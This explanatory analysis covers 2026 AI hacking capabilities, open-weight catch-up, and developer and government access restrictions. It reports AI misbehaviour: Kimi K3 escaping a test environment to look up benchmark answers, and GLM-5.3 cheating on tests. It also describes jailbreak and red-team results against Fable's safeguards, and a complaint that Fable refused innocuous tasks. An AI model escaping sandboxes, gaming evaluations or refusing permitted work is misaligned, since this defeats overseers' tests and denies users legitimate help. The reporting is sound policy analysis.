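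Scores can also be too high if a model cheats and testers don't notice. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

The Decoder suggests why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other work. Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, had accused Moonshot of "distilling" Anthropic's Fable, which means training Kimi K3 on Fable's answers. Fable's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have contained few examples of exploit writing. If this is right, restrictions on a closed model also limit the hacking ability of models distilled from it. But the explanation depends on the accusation being true, and developers have other ways to teach a model to hack.

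### Why the April jump could have lengthened the lag

GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro matched closed models released before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out. AISI therefore warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

By July, the jump had opened a gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.2. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview's odds of success were 2.9 times as high on CTF tasks and 4.9 times as high on ExploitBench.

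By a rough calculation, open models might have needed 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend, so a closed model on the trend would have reached its level in November 2026. An open model 4 to 7 months behind that trend would have reached it between March and June 2027. The lag would have grown even if open models had kept improving as fast as before.

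### Has an open-weight model caught up with Mythos Preview?

Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 has probably matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview in exploit development. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks for safety testing because it thought the model was so capable of finding and exploiting flaws. The weights came out in late August, a little under five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

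Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in Anthropic's analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits on its own. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Chance could easily explain the difference.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and might gain if governments restricted open-weight models, so it is not a neutral judge. But CAISI published its own assessment twelve days earlier, and Le Fil IA reports that CAISI's tests support Anthropic's conclusions.

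Z.ai's own figures also put GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with the 57.2% CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3's score was more than twice that of GLM-5.2. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

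Z.ai's claims still need outside checks like these. The company placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test. Irregular also caught GLM-5.3 cheating in some of its tests, which is another reason for caution (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

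The evidence for other skills is weaker. In another set of Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result so far for an open model but still trailed the leaders.

Z.ai and its partners used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 confirmed vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. Like the totals from Project Glasswing, this count depends on how hard people looked. In Semgrep's test with known flaws, GLM-5.3 found slightly fewer than GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8%, but that test no longer distinguishes between strong models.

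Nobody has yet shown that an open model matches Mythos Preview at attacking networks or finding flaws. The best closed models had also improved by the time GLM-5.3's weights came out. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about a week later and reported that it scored 100% on ExploitBench.

Blanco also reports a counterargument from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. By 6 October, more than a month after the weights were released, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3. This is weak evidence about what the model can do, because attacks often become public late. The attackers described in the NCSC's later warning about cheap open models used known weaknesses, and exploiting those doesn't require a model as good as Mythos Preview.

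### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of its next open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed hacking-related data from the model's training material and practice tasks but kept general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

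Constantin gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test, in which models exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Score | Odds compared with Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% | 8.5 times |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 12 times |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 times |

Removing the data cut the odds of success by more than half, but the released model was still far better than Kimi K3. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from general skills such as programming, or from hacking material that Moonshot failed to remove.

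The cuts also put K3.1 Pro just below V4.1-Flash, the open model that helped human hackers in the experiment by Yu and colleagues. Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have scored higher than V4.1-Flash on this test. Moonshot's own figures therefore suggest that the company met its aim, but only because a rival had already released a stronger model.

The test is most useful for comparing the two versions of K3.1 Pro, because the same company tested both and they differ mainly in their training data. But it may understate the effect of the cuts on harder work, since a score of 90.5% leaves little room for a higher one. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is behind the best closed models, but the test is much less useful for estimating how far behind, because outsiders can't check how hard the tasks are or what counts as a success.

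Kimi K3's results suggest that Moonshot's test is fairly easy, since the model solved a third of the tasks but never achieved arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench. Moonshot may have chosen easier targets, or it may count less severe exploits as successes. K3.1 Pro's 81% score therefore doesn't prove that it has caught up with Mythos Preview.

Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. A month later, no independent group appeared to have released a test of the model's hacking ability. It is also unknown how much of the missing skill others could restore by training the model further.

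### Rival closed developers

OpenAI caught up with Anthropic faster than the open-weight developers did, at least on some skills. GPT-5.5 came out within weeks of Mythos Preview and finished The Last Ones as often as the first Mythos Preview checkpoint that AISI tested. But it was clearly worse at exploit development, so the lag on that skill is longer than a few weeks.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which was out by mid-July, gives a better estimate. OpenAI reported that it scored 73.5% on ExploitBench, compared with the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. The two setups differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that OpenAI had caught up in a little over three months at most. It may have done so earlier with GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported on 23 June, two weeks after Mythos 5 came out, that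 GPT-5.5-Cyber beat it on key benchmarks. One of those benchmarks was CyberGym, though, where small differences mean little.

When a rival releases a closed model with the same capability, the rival sets its own rules for access, but its safeguards still restrict attackers. For example, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, while OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public with filters. In exploit development, GLM-5.3's weights were then released only about six weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol.

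## How have developers and governments restricted the newest models?

Anthropic kept its first Mythos model from the public for nine weeks in the spring of 2026. Later restrictions on whole general-purpose models lasted about three weeks or less. The measures still in force mostly limit what particular customers can do with a model that anyone can buy.

| Measure | Start (2026) | People excluded | What they could still use | Duration |
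|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview for Project Glasswing partners only | 7 April | Everyone outside about 50 organisations, later about 200 | Opus models | Nine weeks, until Fable 5 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber for selected defenders only | 7 May | Nearly all customers | GPT-5.5, with fewer refusals for verified defenders | Continues with newer Cyber models |
| One model sold as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Unvetted customers, for flagged requests only | Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 for flagged requests | Continues with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
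| US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June | Foreign nationals by law, everyone in practice | Opus 4.8 and rival models | Fable 5 returned after 19 days |
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | Everyone outside a small group of partners | GPT-5.5 | About three weeks at most |
| Phased release of GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Customers outside OpenAI's Daybreak programme | GPT-5.6 Sol | Days for ordinary work, longer for advanced hacking tasks |

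### Withholding a model

Project Glasswing began with roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more in over 15 countries, many of them in sectors such as power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access.

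Anthropic chose the new partners largely by how much damage an attack on them could do. It estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner also had to meet security requirements, because a careless one could have let attackers reach the model.

This restriction excluded nearly all defenders along with the attackers. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced tools, about a thousand times as many as Glasswing then included. It also expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. The first open-weight model to rival Mythos Preview at exploit development arrived in less than three months.

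On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release. The nine weeks ended a week later, when it released Fable 5 and described the new safeguards as strong enough. Work on them must have been well advanced by 2 June, because the company says it had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before launch.

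### Splitting one model by its safeguards

Fable 5 differs from Mythos 5 in its classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse and pass flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Users see a notice each time. At launch, Anthropic reported that requests were passed to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions. Existing Glasswing partners could upgrade to Mythos 5, which doesn't block their cybersecurity work in this way.

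In June, the classifiers covered exploit writing and the other parts of an attack, such as moving between machines on a network. They also covered work useful to both attackers and defenders, such as searching for vulnerabilities. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on hacking tests in a mode where flagged requests got no answer, and the model made no progress, but nobody tried to evade the safeguards in those tests.

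Ordinary customers still get an answer, so they lose only the difference in capability between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. On CyScenarioBench, Mythos 5's odds of success were about 2.9 times those of Opus 4.8. The restriction has since narrowed, because Fable 5.1 lets everyone search source code for flaws.

The 5% figure is an average, and the classifiers affect people unevenly. A security researcher may trigger them all day, even if a marketing copywriter never does. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, complaining that Fable refused even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post".

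### How well Fable's safeguards held

Anthropic's best-known figures come from a test in which an automated attacker tried to make a model complete short offensive tasks. The attacker had 400 turns and could go back and try again when the model blocked it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time with Fable 5 and 56.6% with the older Opus 4.8, so its odds of success were about 23 times as high with Opus 4.8.

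These figures are weak evidence about serious attacks. Anthropic warned that the tasks were mostly simple and unrepresentative of real use, and that some involved only encrypting files on a remote server. On more complex and realistic tasks, it had not yet seen anyone get past the released product's safeguards.

The comparison also measures resistance to misuse, which is different from offensive uplift. Opus 4.8 could evidently do many of these tasks and anyone could buy it, so an attacker who failed with Fable could get the same simple help from Opus. The safeguards matter most for tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do, and the 5.4% figure doesn't separate those from the rest.

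SC Media, citing Fable 5's system card, reported that outside testers had mixed results. In a public contest with about 100,000 attempts, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Contestants did find two narrower jailbreaks, both on simpler tasks. The testing company Trajectory Labs exploited a flaw in Firefox after five days of work, but it was using Opus 4.8 with an earlier version of Fable's safeguards.

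UK AISI made more progress with the final version. Within a few hours it got answers to individual questions about finding and exploiting flaws, and after about two days it got the model to take several malicious steps in a row, but it did not complete a long attack. AISI cautioned that its testing was brief and its methods new, so the time it needed can't be used to compare Fable with other models.

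Anthropic considers it probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before attackers use them widely. That aim is reasonable against ordinary criminals, but a state agency could spend much more than two days testing the safeguards.

### Vetted access at OpenAI

OpenAI started vetting security users before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, launching Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*, OpenAI expanded the programme in April to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, and offered those in the top tier a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber.

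OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access as of May. Ordinary customers got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals for work such as analysing malware and checking patches, though it still blocked activities such as stealing credentials or attacking other people's systems. A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure got GPT-5.5-Cyber for jobs such as authorised penetration testing.

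These levels differed mainly in what the model was willing to do. OpenAI said it did not intend the first GPT-5.5-Cyber to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5. The pattern is even clearer with the next version, GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced on 10 August. It scored hardly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the revised ExploitGym. But when OpenAI measured how often each model would carry out a set of advanced hacking requests, the difference was enormous:

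| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI created two tiers for approved defenders, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue removes the outer filters from a general-purpose model, which helps with everyday defensive work but barely changes the test results because Sol itself still refuses. Red gives access to the specialised Cyber models. OpenAI wrote the test, and the output of a completed request might not work in a real attack, so the table is evidence only of what each tier permits.

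To join, people and organisations must verify their identity, accept limits on use and make legal declarations about their work. OpenAI also monitors what they do. Since 1 September it has required individual members to log in with a hardware security key, a physical device that makes it harder for attackers to bypass the identity check by taking over a member's account.

### The pause and release of GPT-6 Astra

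On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access.

The company had already stopped some training for two weeks after its models reached Hugging Face's systems in July. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August, according to OpenAI. Unlike customer vetting, these measures were meant to stop the model from doing damage during development and to stop anyone from stealing it.

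OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming the Critical rating. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of Daybreak organisations got it first, with other paying customers to follow "in the coming days". Their version would refuse "advanced cybersecurity tasks", according to Fortune (2026). Even within Daybreak, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work at first.

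In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get past the safeguards, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of harmful hacking requests, a large improvement on Sol's 41%. The 8.5% is not comparable with Anthropic's 5.4% because the two companies used different tasks and attackers.

OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Two people with the same subscription can therefore get different answers to the same question.

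### Export controls in June

The US government imposed the most drastic restriction on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing either model to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. The order came after the government learned that researchers at Amazon had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards.

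The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models worldwide, including for Americans. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries received no warning and had no contractual remedy. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide to the order by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI companies to consider whether they need nationality checks.

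Access came back in stages. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating the return of Mythos 5 for its other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

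The order may have withheld very little that attackers couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws that Fable had found in Amazon's tests. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion. The finding also applies only to the results Amazon reported, and the government may have worried that somebody would find a more serious way around the safeguards.

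In return, Anthropic added a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also caused more false alarms during ordinary programming. It also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and to warn it quickly about serious jailbreaks.

The company began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. One of the four proposed criteria is how much a jailbreak lets the user do beyond what existing tools, including weaker AI models, already allow. This is close to offensive uplift, which the developers' own capability thresholds leave out. If Anthropic's tests were right, the June case would score low on this criterion.

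OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went through a milder version of the same process. On 26 June, OpenAI launched it to a small group of partners at the government's request and told the government who they were. Fortune (2026) links the limited launch to an executive order of 2 June that directed agencies to develop a system for vetting models before release. OpenAI had rated Sol below its Critical level, so the government was asking for more caution than OpenAI had planned based on that rating.

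### The arrangements for Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

By November, both companies were offering their newest general-purpose models to the public. Anyone can use the model behind Mythos 5.2 by buying Fable 5.2, and OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra to ordinary subscribers. The restrictions apply to advanced hacking requests and the people who make them.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted organisations can use the less restricted version. Security teams apply through the Cyber Verification Program, and biologists through a separate life sciences programme. The cyber programme originally loosened safeguards only on Opus and Sonnet models. It now also covers Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, and offers broader permissions on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

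A rule covering only the Mythos tier would no longer make sense, because Opus 5.5 has overtaken Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users could get in September. Without safeguards, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, so its odds of success were about 1.5 times those of Opus 5.5.

Some customers can also benefit from Mythos but can't give it instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that business customers could have the model scan their own code through Claude Security, which now runs on Mythos 5.2. They receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but they can't ask the model to write an exploit. The list would still be useful to an attacker, so Anthropic limits the service to code the customer owns.

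OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers and to developers on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Ten weeks earlier, it had released the model's predecessor to selected organisations first, although it rates both models Critical. For Astra, OpenAI relied on tighter safeguards for high-risk cyber requests.

The main exception is GPT-6 Cyber, which ordinary customers can't use even for harmless work. If it was tested on the same version of ExploitGym as GPT-6 Astra, which was run with reduced safeguards, its odds of success are about 1.3 times Astra's. That difference is much smaller than the one between a model that writes an exploit when asked and one that refuses.

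## Does restricting only the newest models reduce the risk?

Restricting the newest model reduces the risk of attacks if the model is much better than anything attackers can already use, and if defenders fix flaws before other models catch up. In April 2026, the first condition held for exploit development. The second has held for some companies that repair their own software, but not for most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic has reported.

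### Counting only the harm a restriction prevents

A restriction deserves credit only for harm that attackers couldn't have done with another model. Its net benefit is roughly:

net benefit = months of lag × (extra harm × share denied − defensive loss)

The extra harm is the additional monthly damage attackers would cause by switching from the best unrestricted model to the newest one. The share denied is the part of that harm the restriction prevents. The defensive loss is the monthly damage that excluded defenders would have prevented with the newest model.

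As an invented example, suppose attackers break into 100 companies a month with the models they have, and would break into 120 with the newest one. If restricting the newest model stops 80% of the 20 extra break-ins, but the excluded defenders would have prevented 6, the net benefit is 16 − 6 = 10 fewer break-ins a month, or 50 over a five-month lag. The 100 break-ins that happen anyway don't affect the net benefit, which is easy to forget when a developer describes how dangerous its new model is.

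If the gap between the two models halves, attackers lose half as much, but so do the excluded defenders, and the net benefit falls to about 5. A restriction is therefore nearly pointless when the gap is small, but not harmful in itself. However, the burden of vetting, false alarms and interrupted service stays about the same whatever the gap, so it outweighs the benefit once the gap is small enough.

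The gap between successive models can differ for attackers and defenders. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview brought a large gain in exploit development and an uncertain gain in finding flaws. In May, Anthropic wrote that many generally available models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Defenders mostly need to find and fix flaws, while an attacker who relies on a new flaw also has to exploit it. Restricting exploit writing should therefore hinder attackers more than defenders, although some defenders use exploits to check that a flaw is real.

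Restricting the newest models also postpones some of the harm rather than preventing it. A strong new model lets attackers exploit a stock of old flaws, and any that nobody fixes during the lag will still be there for the first attacker who gets an equally good model.

### How fast defenders fix what they find

Anthropic justified Project Glasswing by arguing that other companies would soon build equally capable models, so the most important defenders needed "an asymmetric advantage" first. AISI similarly describes the lag of open-weight models as "preparation time" for defenders who can use the best closed models. Both arguments depend on how defenders use that time.

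Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. By 22 May, project maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, according to figures preserved in a mailing-list message hosted by the security project Openwall (2026). By 2 November, they had patched 629 of 5,087. The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws roughly tripled because Anthropic reported more than six new flaws for every one that maintainers patched.

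Many of the reports were still recent in November, so maintainers will eventually fix more than 12% of the flaws. But even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, 61% of those flaws would have had no known patch more than five months later.

The number of unpatched reports may overstate the number of unfixed vulnerabilities. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, and some of those are presumably false alarms. Anthropic may also miss fixes that maintainers release without announcing them. Even if every known patch were for one of the 1,862 independently checked reports, only about a third of those would have been fixed.

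VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a bleaker count, with 217 of 37,966 findings marked as fixed. Poireault (2026) reports the same figure in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic had not yet reported most of those findings to anyone, so the total is a better measure of how much checking remains than of how fast maintainers work.

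Neither count covers the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026). That omission could be very large, since The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) puts Glasswing's total at no fewer than 129,000 verified flaws. The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was "a big problem" (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, 2026). Outsiders still cannot verify most of the partners' repairs.

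Companies that control their own code seem to patch flaws faster. Anthropic gave this control as a main reason its business customers could patch thousands of flaws within weeks, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers. It said in May that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. But only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported had been patched by then, so the average presumably left out the slow cases. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write patches.

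By October, Anthropic (2026) itself wrote of Glasswing that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

### From a published flaw to an attack

A patch doesn't protect a system until someone installs it. Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, reports data from 1,293 firms in which 86% to 97% of the open critical and high-severity flaws were more than 90 days old. The data show that many serious flaws stay open for months, but not that firms usually take that long to fix one. If a firm fixes nine flaws in ten within a week and never fixes the tenth, almost all its open flaws will soon be old ones.

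How quickly attackers use a newly published flaw is less certain. By November, VulnCheck had tracked 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and knew of attacks using only two of them. That is reassuring, but victims often discover attacks late, and the count doesn't show how soon after publication the attacks came.

Tests give a rough idea of how short that time could become. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a working exploit within two hours for about a quarter of the known flaws. A real attacker also has to find a vulnerable target and get past its defences, so an attack may take longer than two hours. But the result suggests that writing the exploit will often no longer cause much of the delay.

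The NCSC has drawn a similar conclusion. In its 1 December post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, it warns that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency wants organisations to patch internet-connected systems "within hours (rather than days)".

The software industry's conventions are much slower. People who find a flaw usually publish it 90 days later, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, to give users time to update. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, will publish after 90 days whether or not a patch exists, and will cut the period to 30 days in 2028, according to *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (Zorz, 2026). A shorter deadline pushes slow companies to patch faster,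 but if they miss it, their users are exposed sooner.

### A worked example: is the lag long enough?

Suppose a defender finds a flaw on the day a restricted model comes out, and users take 45 days to install the patch. The table compares three repair times with three possible head starts. The shortest head start, 70 days, is about the time between successive Mythos models, so a rule that covers only the newest generation would restrict each model for about that long. The other two, four and seven months, are AISI's estimates of the open-weight lag.

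| Time until the patch | Users protected after | 70-day head start | 120-day head start | 210-day head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 59 days | 11 days to spare | 61 days to spare | 151 days to spare |
| 90 days | 135 days | 65 days late | 15 days late | 75 days to spare |
| More than 164 days | More than 209 days | Over 139 days late | Over 89 days late | Almost nothing to spare, at best |

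The last row covers flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May and that were still unpatched on 2 November. For these flaws, even the longest head start ends at about the time users would be safe.

A rule covering only the newest generation therefore does little except for flaws that can be fixed quickly. Withholding a whole tier until open models catch up helps more. The weights of GLM-5.3, which probably matched Mythos Preview in exploit development, came out just under five months after Mythos Preview, so a flaw that took 90 days to patch would have been closed for most users just before the release of those weights.

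These times are best cases, because defenders don't find every flaw on the first day. In May, Anthropic had another 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported to maintainers. Defenders lose three months of their head start on any flaw that goes unreported for three months.

### Do attackers need the newest model?

Judging by the attacks seen so far, most don't need the newest model. Criminals and spies have mainly used stolen passwords, known flaws and badly configured systems, and an older model is usually good enough for that. Woodward and Rogoyski write that AI "does not yet create access where cyber-hygiene is sound". If so, the newest model adds little harm, and restricting it achieves little.

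However, a few severe attacks can do more harm than many ordinary ones. If one attack on a power company did as much damage as 1,000 ordinary break-ins, a model that enabled one such attack every four years would add about as much harm as the 20 extra break-ins a month in the first example.

The evidence for this reply has become stronger since the summer. Both Astras took over Zero Energy, a simulated network that followed many of the usual security practices. Irregular concluded that attackers with GPT-6 Astra could be a significant danger to real systems. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet its security standards. The agency also warns that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation. So the objection is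 sound for everyday crime but weaker for organisations whose defences would have stopped an Opus model and might not stop an Astra.

Rivals also catch up quickly. A guest commentator at RUSI, a British defence think tank, argued that Mythos belonged to "a capability class that is likely to diffuse" rather than being a single model that anyone could contain. Two days after the announcement, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the debate as "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion". He argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results, according to *That Mythos Moment*, a review of the debate by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Other sceptics compared the announcement to OpenAI's in 2019 that its language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full.

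LeCun was replying to a post by AISLE, whose tests showed small models recognising flaws in code that people had already picked out for them. His view is plausible for that task but doesn't fit exploit development, where Mythos Preview was far ahead of Opus 4.6. The GPT-2 comparison is a good reason to distrust a company's warnings about its own product, but outside testers have since measured much of what Mythos Preview can do.

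The argument about rivals is stronger, and Anthropic agreed with its premise. A rival's closed model doesn't undo the restriction's effect if it has safeguards too. But attackers will go to whichever capable model is easiest to misuse, so how much the restriction denies them depends on the weakest safeguards among the leading developers. One company can withhold its own model, but attackers will still get the capability once a less careful rival offers it.

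Open-weight models are harder to restrict. AISI says releasing a highly capable one creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" because users can remove its safeguards and nobody can withdraw the copies. In April, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Fortune (2026) that a gap of about six months did little to reduce the underlying risk.

Bengio and AISI agree about the permanence but value the delay differently. If copies will eventually be available to everyone for good, defenders will have better tools than attackers only in the months before that. How much those months help depends on the repair times above. A company that patches in two weeks has ample time in a six-month delay, but the same delay does little for a project whose volunteers are still working through reports from May.

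A restriction should also loosen as open models improve, because it no longer denies attackers anything once they can download an equally capable model. Fable still passes most requests for exploits to Opus 4.8, which is weaker at that work than Mythos Preview. An unvetted defender who asks Fable for an exploit to check a flaw therefore probably gets less help than an attacker with enough hardware to run GLM-5.3. The defender could run GLM-5.3 too, but then the restriction makes the defender's work less convenient without protecting anyone.

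### Who loses when access is narrow?

By June, selective access had given AI companies a say in which defenders could use the best tools, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Large companies found it easiest to get access. The first Glasswing partners included some of the richest firms in the world, which could have paid for good security anyway.

The smallest organisations may lose less from restricted access than it seems. A village clinic has no source code to scan, so it would benefit more from its software suppliers having the model than from having it itself. Small software companies and volunteer projects are worse off, because they have code to protect and little money to do it.

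More access wouldn't solve their main problem, though. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports experts' view that the bottleneck is fixing flaws. A maintainer with 40 unfixed reports gains little from a model that finds ten more, but could gain a lot from one that writes good patches. Exclusion from the newest model therefore does less harm when older models already find more flaws than people can fix.

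Anthropic has answered the complaint about exclusion by widening vetted access. In October, the company acknowledged in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its publicly available models "block most cyber work", and offered security teams three levels of access with fewer blocks. It also began sending engineers to critical infrastructure operators and offering free scans to open-source projects. It had already set aside $35 million in credits in August, partly for patching, which addresses the bottleneck more directly than another scanner would.

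Vetting can reduce the loss to defenders without giving most attackers access. But each new member adds an account that somebody could steal or misuse, and small teams may not have time to apply. Vetting works best for organisations that a developer can easily identify, such as a water company, and less well for an independent researcher with no employer to vouch for them.

Vetted access is a much weaker answer for allied states. The US export-control order of June 2026 cut off foreign organisations that Anthropic had already vetted, along with everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to frontier models is "a privilege granted by the producing state" and that the state can withdraw it in days. Even if a developer widens its vetting programme, a foreign hospital or ministry can't rely on access unless the American government also guarantees it.

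LeCun objected to the order on different grounds, comparing it to a ban on the printing press. *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) quotes him as saying "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." The comparison is weak, because a book can't attack a network. But nationality is a crude way to separate attackers from defenders, since the order as written denied access to British hospitals while allowing it to American criminals.

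Woodward and Rogoyski don't think most countries can solve this by training their own frontier models. Two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run such systems. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiated guarantees of access, control over where models run, shared regional projects, better basic security, and open-weight models as a fallback. Relying on open-weight models conflicts with efforts to keep dangerous capabilities out of them, since the same models that worry AISI could let an ally's defenders keep working after the next export order.

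They also concede that the danger is mostly in the future, because basic security failings still cause most successful intrusions. An ally that lost Fable for 19 days in June probably suffered little extra harm from attacks. The harm would have been greater if its defenders had come to depend on the model, or if the order had lasted a year.

### Which alternative works best?

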